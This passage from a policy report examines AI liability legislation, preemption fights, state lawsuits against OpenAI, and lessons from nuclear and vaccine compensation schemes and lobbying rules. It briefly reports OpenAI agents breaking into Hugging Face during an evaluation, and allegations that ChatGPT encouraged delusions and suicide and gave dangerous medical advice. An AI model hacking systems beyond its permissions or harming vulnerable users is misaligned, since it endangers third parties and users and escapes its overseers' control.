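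The bill covers physical harm, financial and reputational injury, and emotional distress. A job applicant rejected by a biased program could therefore sue under it, which she could not do under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. A winning claimant could also recover reasonable legal costs. In the first section's example, a victim with a 20% chance of winning €1 million had no reason to sue because the case would cost €250,000. If she recovered that cost whenever she won, she would break even on average.

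Proving a careless design could still be difficult. The claimant would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which may require expert knowledge of how the developer trained the model. The bill sets this requirement for careless design claims but not for strict liability claims, so courts would have to decide whether a claimant could avoid it by choosing strict liability.

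Under the bill, a business that uses another company's AI could be dismissed from a lawsuit if the developer was in court and able to pay, unless the business had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the business could be liable in its place. Most businesses that use AI should prefer this arrangement to one that lets developers pass responsibility to their customers. The bill would override only state laws that conflict with it, and states could give victims stronger protection.

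Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would protect developers of tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers publish technical information about those tools. NBC News reported that the bill offers no immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct and does not cover self-driving vehicles. Lummis said professionals would remain responsible for their advice and decisions. But if a careful doctor relied on a negligently designed diagnostic program and had no sign that it was wrong, an injured patient would have no negligence claim against either the developer or the doctor.

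| Proposal | Main effect | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Federal right to sue developers, with strict liability for defects | Introduced in the Senate, 2025 |
| RISE Act | Shield for developers of professional tools | Introduced in the Senate, 2025 |
| Great American AI Act, later the FRONTIER Act | Federal safety duties in place of some state laws | Draft in June 2026, introduced in the House in July |
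| Senate draft | Duty of care for catastrophic risks, and override of state AI laws | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Easier lawsuits against developers for harm by AI agents | Discussion draft, October 2026 |

Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Congress does not appear to have passed any of the proposals in the table by early December. In November, New York was still registering developers under a state law that the House bill would override.

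Interest in liability grew in the autumn, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That could help people who never used the AI system and have no contract with its maker.

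### When preemption becomes a shield

Trahan had also written the June draft, the Great American AI Act, with the California Republican Jay Obernolte. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, where development means what a developer does before deployment. Large developers would instead have to publish safety plans and submit to audits, with civil penalties for violations.

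Under the draft, an injured person could still bring ordinary claims such as negligence. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, states that the draft would preserve common-law remedies, including product liability claims, and state laws on activities that occur upon or after deployment. It describes the California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced models as "federalized" rather than overridden, because the draft would adopt similar duties nationwide and let state attorneys general help enforce them.

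The Senate Commerce Committee published a critique of a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. The critique warned that the proposal would block wrongful-death cases, "no matter how avoidable the harm was". It relied on Supreme Court decisions that treat court-made liability rules as a form of regulation, so a ban on "regulating" AI could also bar lawsuits unless it clearly preserved them.

Many preemption proposals exempt "generally applicable" laws, such as those on negligence or consumer protection. LawAI, a legal research institute, found little case law interpreting this phrase and expects courts to disagree about it. A general negligence rule would probably qualify for the exemption, but a state law that eased the burden of proof only for victims of AI might not. Companies could spend years litigating the question, and some victims would settle for less because of the uncertainty.

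Specialists disagreed about the June draft. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* calls its preemption extremely narrow, while Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it sweeping. Much of the disagreement may be about which laws to count. The clause leaves alone most state laws that affect AI, but it preempts several of the most important ones written for AI developers.

The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), J.B. Branch of the consumer group said Big Tech was celebrating the draft. But ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* listed opposition from some in industry among the reasons the draft was unlikely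 to pass. The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission also rejected it, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. In a summary quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), they present uniform standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. OpenAI made the same argument in Illinois, but this is weak evidence of its influence, because supporters of preemption in many industries have used the argument for decades.

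Senate leaders were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. According to a Reuters report summarised by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would give developers a duty of care to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block some unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The duty would help injured people only if they could sue for its breach, and negotiators had not published text that would settle whether they could.

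### Anthropic's own draft

Anthropic opposed preemption proposals in 2025, but by October 2026 it was privately circulating a federal bill that would preempt some state AI laws. Politico published the leaked text on 16 October. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override the main state laws on advanced models (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risks.

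Under the draft, the US Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft would probably make it harder than it is under existing law to get a court order against developing a dangerous model.

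Anthropic's draft would limit state courts' power to prevent a disaster, whereas the Illinois shield would have barred claims for damages after one. A company could consistently oppose the shield and support limits on the courts, especially if it feared that officials might misuse the power to stop its models. Hashim attributes the draft partly to this fear, since the federal executive branch had already targeted Anthropic.

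*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after several days of criticism, Anthropic said its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. As in Illinois, a company backed down after publicity, but this time the critics were reacting to a text the company had meant to show only to lawmakers.

### What failed bills leave out

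AI developers did not share a single position on liability in these cases. Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite sides in Illinois, and Anthropic negotiated over SB 1047 while OpenAI opposed it. Such divisions probably make shields harder to pass, because legislators can no longer assume that the whole industry needs a protection when one developer wants it and another publicly attacks it.

The effect of publicity is harder to judge, because most bills fail anyway and critics had called SB 3444 unlikely to pass. A better test would compare similar shield proposals, some widely reported and others ignored, to see which survived. The six chatbot bills might allow part of that comparison, because their limits on lawsuits were less noticeable than a liability shield for disasters that kill 100 people.

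Judging companies' influence by failed bills also underestimates it, because companies may get what they want before legislators publish a text, as they can with agency rules. A lobbyist involved in the Senate talks, for example, was among the sources for the Reuters report on them. Researchers can trace Anthropic's influence in California only because the bill was already public when the company made its requests, in a letter that also became public.

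### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive marketing among the usual legal theories in chatbot cases.

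Most of these claims would probably survive the shields described above. The RISE Act covers tools used by professionals, so it would not cover a chatbot that gave medical advice directly to a teenager. The Illinois shield would not have bound courts applying other states' laws, and it would have applied only to harm involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. But a company might invoke a similar shield by arguing that a chatbot that encouraged suicide had, without human intervention, done something that would be a crime if a person did it. If courts added together the harm to separate users, the company could use this defence only once there were at least 100 victims.

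Some of the chatbot bills allowed only attorneys general to enforce them. This limit would not affect the states' cases, but the families suing OpenAI privately could not rely on the new duties.

California's lawsuit of 16 November is more exposed to preemption. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the suit alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The attack happened during an evaluation, and if the models had not yet been deployed, the state would be challenging conduct that the June House draft defines as development. Claims under a California law written for AI developers could then fail, while claims under general law should continue. Under Anthropic's leaked wording, the state might still win money but be unable to get a state court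 to suspend a model over catastrophic risk.

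## Liability limits for nuclear power and vaccines

Illinois's SB 3444 would have given AI developers a liability shield in return for published safety documents. When Congress limited liability for two older industries, it also created systems for paying victims. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what nuclear companies owe after an accident, and the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 protects vaccine makers from most lawsuits.

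### What the nuclear industry told Congress

In the 1950s, the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants. The companies told Congress that a major accident was extremely unlikely, but that they would have to withdraw unless lawmakers limited their liability, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Insurers offered $60 million of cover per reactor, the most they could provide for a risk they had never insured.

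A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst nuclear accident could cause $7 billion of property damage. Congress limited liability to $560 million, with $60 million coming from insurers and $500 million from the government. Victims of the worst accident would have received about 8% of their property losses, mostly from taxpayers.

The companies' two claims were compatible, since even a remote chance of bankruptcy can deter investors. But legislators could not easily test the threat to withdraw, because the industry barely existed and the government badly wanted to establish it.

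### Who would pay after a reactor accident

The nuclear industry now provides most of the compensation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each plant site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If damage to the public exceeds that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. Together, these provide up to $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would decide whether to pay further compensation, but the law doesn't specify a funding source.

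If an accident at one reactor caused $10 billion of damage, insurance would pay the first $500 million, and owners would pay $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. Every owner therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. Owners don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the maximum of $158 million per reactor would take more than six years.

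After a severe release of radiation, the companies must also give up most of their legal defences, a condition Congress added in 1966. This makes a victim's case much easier to prove, so the law combines a limit on the total payment with something close to strict liability.

The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, describes in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* how insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Evacuees got cash quickly, but the last litigation did not end until 2003. No accident has required the pooled payments, so nobody knows how well they would work.

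### How large the subsidy is

Critics call the limit a subsidy, because nuclear companies do not have to insure against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a secure source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million a year per reactor in 1990. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000 in 2008.

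The main difficulty is estimating the probability of an accident that has almost never happened. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, which leaves about $42 billion uncovered. If the chance of such an accident at a site is 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected uncovered damage is about $420,000 a year, but it rises to $4.2 million if the chance is 1 in 10,000. Both probabilities are invented, but experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten.

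It is also unclear what the liability limit should be compared with. Without the law, a company worth $10 billion that caused $30 billion of damage would go bankrupt, and its victims would receive little more than $10 billion. Under the law, they could receive $16.3 billion, so the law can increase what victims of very large accidents get.

The law also greatly reduces what the careless company pays. In this example, the company would lose $10 billion without the law, but with it would owe about $166 million for its reactor, the same as every other owner. It would still lose the plant and have to clean up the site, and the NRC could punish it. But liability to the public would give it much less reason to prevent the accident, an effect that the dispute over the subsidy tends to obscure.

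### Five renewals of the nuclear limit

The government's authority to cover new reactors expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed it five times and has changed important terms. In 1975, for example, it introduced the pooled payments, which gradually replaced the government's $500 million for large reactors. In 1988 it raised the maximum payment from $5 million to $63 million per reactor.

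Before the last renewal, the law also required the NRC to report to Congress by the end of 2021 on whether to continue or modify the system, and to examine nuclear safety, the condition of the industry and the availability of private insurance. The Department of Energy (2023) argued for keeping the protection for contractors that run its nuclear sites, saying that it supported safety and had no adequate alternative. The department relies on those contractors, so it had an interest in the outcome.

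In 2024, Congress extended the authority by 40 years, to the end of 2065, as part of a large spending act.

That extension did not change the rules for reactors with a capacity below 100 megawatts. They do not contribute to the pool, and their total liability is still limited to $560 million, the figure from 1957. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors. Under the rules in force in early 2025, the plant would need one insurance policy of at most $74 million, and the federal government would pay for further damage up to the $560 million limit. The NRC has studied higher coverage for such reactors.

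### Why vaccine makers got a shield

The vaccine industry's threat to leave was easier to check. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, television programmes and worried parents blamed injuries on the whooping cough vaccine. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), claimants filed nine lawsuits against makers of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

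*Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, adds that the remaining vaccine makers raised their prices. Congress could see vaccine companies leaving the market, whereas in 1957 it had only heard that nuclear companies might leave.

Parents of injured children also organised, forming Dissatisfied Parents Together in 1982. The group worked with legislators and the American Academy of Pediatrics on the bill. The parents wanted safety measures as well as money, and the Act requires doctors to record and report serious reactions and to give parents written information about vaccines. The law professor Dorit Reiss, in CIDRAP's *It's time to fix vaccine injury compensation*, calls the result a compromise. Manufacturers wanted protection from lawsuits, and families, most of whom were losing in court, wanted an easier way to get compensation.

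### How the vaccine programme pays claims

An injured person files a petition against the federal government instead of suing the manufacturer. Court officers called special masters decide the case, and she does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. If her injury is listed in the official Vaccine Injury Table and began within the stated period, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. For other injuries, she must prove causation. The programme usually pays her lawyer even if she loses, so people can bring claims that would otherwise cost more than they are worth.

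The money comes from a tax of $0.75 for each disease that a dose protects against. The fund held $4.66 billion at the end of September 2025, according to KFF. The tax raised $131 million that year, less than the $169 million the fund earned in interest.

Someone who claims a vaccine injury must go through the vaccine injury compensation programme before suing the manufacturer for more than $1,000. They can then sue if they reject the programme's decision, or if they withdraw a petition that is still undecided after 240 days. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) notes that even then the law generally bars claims over unavoidable side effects.

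In *Bruesewitz*, the parents of a girl who developed seizures after a vaccination argued that her injury was avoidable because the company could have sold a safer design. The Supreme Court ruled against them six to two, holding that if a manufacturer made a vaccine properly and gave adequate warnings, the Act bars every claim that the vaccine's design was defective. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the ruling left nobody with a legal duty to improve designs.

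An example supports her concern. Suppose a manufacturer could spend $20 million on a new design that would prevent 100 injuries, each costing the fund $500,000. The change would save $30 million overall, but the manufacturer would pay the full $20 million and still owe the same tax. Regulators and doctors can still push companies towards safer products, and the whooping cough vaccine behind the 1980s lawsuits is no longer in use. But the tax adds no such pressure, because it doesn't rise with the number of injuries a vaccine causes.

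### What claimants have received

By August 2026, the programme had decided 26,670 petitions and compensated 13,310 of them, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that helps run it. The programme had paid about $5.7 billion, including lawyers' fees.

HRSA also says that the programme compensated about one person for every million vaccine doses distributed between 2006 and 2024, but its own table shows 11,050 people compensated for 5.65 billion doses, or almost two per million. Neither rate measures how often vaccines cause injuries, because about 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the government did not accept that the vaccine was responsible.

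KFF found that 28% of decided petitions won compensation in the decade to 2015, and 77% did in the following decade. The addition of shoulder injuries from vaccination to the Table in 2017 probably contributed to this rise. These injuries are relatively mild, which helps explain why the average award fell from more than $900,000 in 2000 to about $138,000 in 2025.

The vaccine injury program has long been criticized for delay. In 1989, Congress told the special masters to decide petitions within 240 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) cites a 2014 study by the congressional auditor GAO, which put the average wait for a decision at five and a half years for petitions dating from 1999 or later, or three and a half excluding those about autism. HRSA now reports that petitions take two to three years. The law allows only eight special masters,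 who had more than 3,400 pending petitions in September 2025.

The limit on compensation for pain and suffering and the fixed payment for a death have both stayed at $250,000 since 1986, although prices have nearly tripled. CIDRAP describes a bipartisan bill that would raise these amounts, add special masters and give people five years to file instead of three. KFF reported in May 2026 that none of the bills to modernise the programme had advanced.

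The right to leave after 240 days was meant to protect claimants from delay, but some lawyers use it mainly to sue in the ordinary courts. One lawyer filed and then withdrew about 320 petitions so that clients could sue the drug company Merck over its Gardasil vaccine. At least one claimant said she had wanted compensation from the programme, but that her lawyer had encouraged her to file only so that she could leave it.

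### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has called the programme corrupt and promised to overhaul it. He wants it to cover more injuries, including autism, though the programme's review found no credible evidence linking autism to vaccines. Adding such a common condition could exhaust the fund.

The Act makes this hard to do quickly. Before changing the Table, the secretary must give an advisory commission at least 90 days to review the proposal and the public 180 days to comment. Opponents can then go to court. According to HRSA (2025), the commission has seats for parents of injured children, a lawyer for claimants and a lawyer for manufacturers.

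These safeguards depend on the secretary, who appoints the commission's members. The commission is supposed to meet four times a year, but it did not meet between July 2024 and 29 December 2025. The Big Cities Health Coalition's *Letter to ACCV on VICP* (2025) complained that the public had only five business days to send written comments for the December meeting. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *RFK Jr.’s vaccine crusade put critical program and public health in danger*, says Kennedy later dismissed four of the nine members. Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Kennedy sought new members for a separate vaccine committee, which the 1986 Act requires and which had not met since 2024.

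Industry and public health groups took the same side. In a comment published by HRSA (2025), the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade association, asked the commission to keep its established principles for changing the Table. Manufacturers plainly have money at stake, but removing a vaccine from the Table could also hurt the people it injured. The maker would lose its liability protection, and injured people would lose access to the compensation fund. A person quoted in Bloomberg Government's *New US Vaccine Guidance for Kids Raises Risk for Injury Program* warned that this could do them "a tremendous amount of damage".

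In October 2026, the administration announced a plan that includes a research clinic, better monitoring and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects, according to *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026). The plan may improve the evidence on injuries, but it does not shorten the queue for compensation.

### Which conditions offset industry influence

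Some conditions attached to these limits are procedural and affect how officials make or review the bargain, while others are substantive and determine what victims receive. Congress created a third American scheme in 2005, when it gave makers of emergency vaccines and drugs immunity from lawsuits and set up a separate programme for injured people. That programme now handles claims about COVID-19 vaccines.

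| Condition | Type | Nuclear power | Childhood vaccines | Emergency vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Procedural | 2065, for new reactors | None | End of 2029 for COVID-19 vaccines |
| Victims in the first negotiation | Procedural | No, as there were none yet | Yes, organised parents | Most were not yet injured |
| Public reporting | Procedural | Report to Congress before expiry | Monthly figures | Limited figures, no reasons for decisions |
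| Source of money | Substantive | Insurance and all reactor owners | Tax on vaccines | Annual government budget |
| Proof | Substantive | Companies give up most defences | Causation presumed for listed injuries | Stricter standard, few listed injuries |

The emergency programme offers claimants far less than the programme for childhood vaccines. It holds no hearings, does not pay for lawyers and allows no appeal to a court. By June 2026 it had found claimants eligible in 149 of 8,004 decisions, or 1.9%, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). The childhood programme has compensated about half of its decided petitions.

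This is the best evidence that victims' participation matters, because organised parents helped negotiate the more generous law. But it compares only two laws. Congress designed the emergency programme for smaller outbreaks, and many COVID-19 claims may have been weak or lacked medical records. The parents also had unusual leverage in 1986, since their lawsuits were driving companies out of the market. People who haven't yet been injured can't threaten to sue, and they rarely have an organisation to speak for them unless someone else pays for it.

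Representation can also become outdated. The advisory commission reserves seats for parents, but adults filed about 94% of petitions between June 2024 and November 2025, according to Pearlman's *Report from the Department of Justice* (2025).

The evidence for expiry dates is mixed. Congress repeatedly improved the terms of the nuclear law when it came up for renewal. The vaccine law has no expiry date, and its $250,000 amounts have not changed in 40 years. Yet Congress left the 1957 limit for small reactors in place through five renewals, and it has amended the vaccine law several times without a deadline. Renewal also gives industry another chance to lobby for better terms.

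The nuclear expiry date puts little pressure on existing companies, because a reactor that already has cover keeps it for as long as it operates. Only companies planning new reactors would lose anything if the authority to grant cover lapsed. Congress could make a limit expire for everyone, which would give protected companies a stronger reason to accept new terms. But investors might then refuse to finance a plant that could lose its protection after ten years, which the limit was meant to prevent.

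Public reporting has exposed problems without fixing them. GAO documented the delays in vaccine cases in 2014, and twelve years later the law still allowed only eight special masters. The substantive conditions have a better record, since the vaccine fund and the nuclear insurers have paid people. These conditions make the bargain fairer to victims, but do little to stop an industry from asking for a lower liability limit or broader protection from lawsuits the next time Congress considers the law.

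## Rules on disclosing and limiting industry contacts

The conditions in the nuclear and vaccine laws applied only after Congress had agreed to limit liability. Other safeguards apply earlier, to the meetings, calls and letters through which companies ask for such limits. Most require officials to record or publish these contacts, and a few restrict the contacts themselves.

### When US officials may talk to companies

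American lawyers call a private communication about a pending rule an ex parte contact. They borrowed the term from the courts, where a judge may not normally hear one side alone. In 1977 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, came close to applying the same standard to agencies.

*Home Box Office Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977) concerned limits on the films and sports that cable companies could sell to viewers. The judges ordered the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to list its private contacts, and the list ran to more than 60 pages. In the five months between the final hearing and the decision, broadcasters met FCC staff or commissioners about 18 times, cable companies nine times, film and sports interests five times each, and public interest groups not at all.

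The judges could not tell whether the meetings had changed the rules, but they objected to having "one administrative record for the public and this court" and another for insiders. They held that once an agency has proposed a rule, its officials should refuse to discuss it privately with interested parties. If they discuss it anyway, the agency must put a summary in the public file. The judges generally exempted contacts made before the proposal.

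The D.C. Circuit soon retreated from its earlier position in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981). Environmentalists had objected to meetings that the EPA held after the comment period on pollution limits for coal power plants. The court allowed the meetings, reasoning that unelected officials owe part of their legitimacy to being accessible and that agencies need information and support from the industries they regulate. The EPA could use only data in the public file to justify the rule, but it had some discretion over which conversations were important enough to record. It did not have to record a White House meeting with the President about the rule.

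This approach is better at exposing secret data than secret pressure. If a company privately gives an agency a cost study and the agency relies on it, the agency has to put the study in the file. If the company threatens to fight the rule in Congress, the agency can weaken the rule and defend it with figures it already has.

Agencies now set much of their own policy on industry contacts. In 2014, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, recommended that agencies disclose who attended each meeting held after a rule is proposed and what they discussed. It advised against restrictions before a proposal, when conversations can help an agency gather information and find agreement. In 1995, the Clinton administration had already ordered agencies to drop restrictions at that stage, except for simple disclosure rules.

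Some agencies have stricter rules. The Department of Transportation's *Guidance on Ex Parte Communications* allows staff to listen and ask clarifying questions but not to negotiate. The department also records contacts that occur before it proposes a rule. The FCC's "Sunshine Rule" prohibits contacts about agenda items in the week before the commission's monthly public meeting.

American rules are therefore loosest before an agency proposes a regulation. In the air pollution study, industry had about 120 times as many informal contacts as public interest groups at this stage. Most federal requests for comment on AI also come at this stage. Agencies' contact rules do not bind state legislators or members of Congress, who write most liability bills.

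### What the Dodd-Frank meeting logs revealed

After the financial crisis, US regulators agreed to publish logs of their meetings on the Dodd-Frank reforms, although general rulemaking law did not require them to. The logs gave researchers a rare view of the period before regulators proposed a rule.

Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, used the logs of five agencies to study the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit and their investments in hedge funds. Banks, other financial companies, their trade groups and their lawyers accounted for 93.1% of the contacts in the 15 months before the proposal. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27 contacts, while public interest groups, unions, the rule's two Senate sponsors and Paul Volcker, the former central banker it was named after, had 31 combined.

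These figures overstate the number of separate meetings, because Krawiec counted each organisation that attended. Four unions at one meeting counted as four contacts, and many banks also attended in groups. The logs showed differences in access that are not visible in the counts. The head of Goldman Sachs met the chair of the SEC with only two of her senior staff present, while nearly all the contacts with unions and public interest groups took place in group meetings.

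Hedge funds mostly asked for a narrow rule, because they wanted banks to keep investing in them. Krawiec had expected some financial companies to oppose each other. Hedge funds, for example, might have wanted a strict rule because they compete with banks' trading desks.

Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, tried to measure what meetings were worth to companies. The study used 904 meeting logs from the Federal Reserve, including 614 meetings that publicly traded companies attended before the Federal Reserve proposed a rule. Libgober then tracked share prices minute by minute after it announced each rule.

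Shares in companies that had met officials before a proposal rose unusually fast once it was published. They also outperformed shares in the most similar competitors that had not met officials, by a total of $1.5 billion to $5 billion. Companies that had sent comments did no better after the final rule than their closest competitors that hadn't.

Libgober argues that early meetings matter because they reach the staff drafting the rule while those staff still have choices to make. For the debit card rule, Federal Reserve staff surveyed 131 banks about their costs and then proposed a price cap of 12 cents per transaction. Several of the Federal Reserve's governors doubted that it should set prices, the proposal drew 11,000 comments, and a repeal bill nearly passed the Senate. The final rule still capped the price, but at about 21 cents. If officials wrote a liability rule the same way, early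 meetings might settle whether to cap damages, and comments might then change the level of the cap.

The meetings may not have caused the share price gains. As with comments, the companies that seek meetings may differ from their competitors in ways the study could not measure. Investors may also have been relieved that a rule was milder than they feared. But if a competitor benefits from a concession without attending the meeting, the comparison understates the meeting's effect.

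The logs varied in quality. The Federal Reserve told all its staff to record meetings, but its logs often didn't identify the rule discussed or what the visitors had said. The Sunlight Foundation's *What the banks' three-year war on Dodd-Frank looks like* (2013) left two agencies out of its count because their data were too poor.

### The EU's register of lobbyists

The EU Transparency Register is a public database in which organisations that try to influence EU policy describe their activities and budgets. Since January 2025, all European Commission managers have been allowed to meet lobbyists only if they are registered, according to the EU Transparency Register's *Commission adopts new transparency measures* (2024). The Commission must also publish details and minutes of these meetings. Agence Europe's *Von der Leyen II Commission adopts its internal working rules* estimates that the change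 added 1,100 officials to the 400 whom the disclosure rule already covered.

The minutes are the most useful part of the reform. The Good Lobby's *The European Commission increases transparency* explains that they should record the main arguments and conclusions. If the minutes show that a company has called a presumption of causation unworkable, a consumer group can answer the argument before the Commission settles its proposal.

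The rule leaves several ways around it:

- It covers heads of unit and above, so a junior official who drafts a text can meet a company without publishing anything.
- The European Commission defines a meeting as an encounter that one side organised, which probably excludes a conversation at a conference.
- DGA Group's *Making sense of the new Commission's Working Methods* (2024), a consultancy's advice to clients, predicted that officials might refuse meetings and gather information at events instead.
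- It does not apply to national ministries, where much of the opposition to the AI Liability Directive arose.

There is little evidence on compliance. The German Green MEP Daniel Freund (2026) points out that registration is not legally required, that there are no effective sanctions, and that the data depend on what lobbyists choose to declare. Even under the new rules, the campaigner who asked for files on Commissioner McGrath's meetings waited months for redacted versions.

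The published data show who gets meetings. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026) cites Corporate Europe Observatory's count of commissioners' meetings on simplifying EU law, a programme that includes changes to the AI Act. In 2025, 84% of these meetings were with business and 7.8% with civil society. Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner in charge of simplification, held 182 of 184 meetings with business. Some imbalance is unsurprising, since companies have an interest in simpler rules. The register doesn't list requests that officials refused, so it doesn't show whether civil society groups asked less often or were refused more often.

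Technology companies are spending more on this access. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* puts their declared spending at €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023, and describes more meetings and a growing focus on AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI have added to the total, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. Freund's lower figure of €73 million for 2026 apparently covers only companies that spend more than €1 million each, so it doesn't mean that spending has halved.

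Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl also compared the Digital Omnibus, a package that would weaken or delay several EU digital laws, with what technology companies had asked for. They went article by article and found a close match, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026). This is evidence of preference attainment, but the Commission already wanted to cut regulation.

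### The tobacco rule

The strictest widely adopted limit on industry contact comes from the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which took effect in 2005. Under Article 5.3, governments must protect their tobacco-control policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Under guidelines the treaty's members adopted in 2008, officials should meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary for regulating them, hold those meetings in public where possible, and publish records of them. The guidelines also advise governments to refuse partnerships with the industry and to avoid giving jobs in tobacco policy to people with ties to it. The United States has signed the treaty but never ratified it.

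Fooks and colleagues (2017) examined the reports that countries file under the treaty and found that governments had implemented the article incompletely and to widely varying degrees. One problem is that health ministries tend to accept the limits while other parts of government keep meeting the industry. In the Philippines, a 2010 circular told officials to avoid unnecessary contact with tobacco companies, but an earlier law gives the industry a seat on the committee that oversees tobacco control. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has criticised the Commission for failing to apply the transparency requirements across all its departments.

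It is harder to find out whether the rule reduces influence. Campaigners publish an index of tobacco industry interference, but it gives countries credit for adopting contact rules, so a country's score may improve only because it adopted them. Governments that limit meetings are also likely to have stronger health ministries and weaker tobacco industries to begin with.

The case for a similar rule on AI liability is that companies' financial interests conflict directly with those of future victims over who pays. Officials can read a company's arguments in a written comment, where opponents can answer them. Libgober's results suggest that private meetings give companies something that written comments do not.

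The case against applying the tobacco guidelines to AI starts with their premise that the industry's interests and public health are irreconcilable. Governments want people to stop smoking, but most want people to use AI for some purposes, such as medical diagnosis. They also know much less about AI systems than developers do. A court's power to order disclosure of a system's records is of little use if the officials who wrote the rule misunderstood what records the system keeps. AI developers also disagree among themselves more than tobacco companies do, so meetings with them can expose officials to competing views.

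A narrower rule might allow private technical briefings but require companies to make requests about burdens of proof, liability caps and liability shields in public. The distinction would be hard to enforce. An engineer who tells officials that a model's decisions cannot be reconstructed is giving them technical information but also arguing about what a defendant should have to disclose. Publishing a summary of every briefing would at least let outside experts challenge such claims.

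### Fake comments and hidden funders

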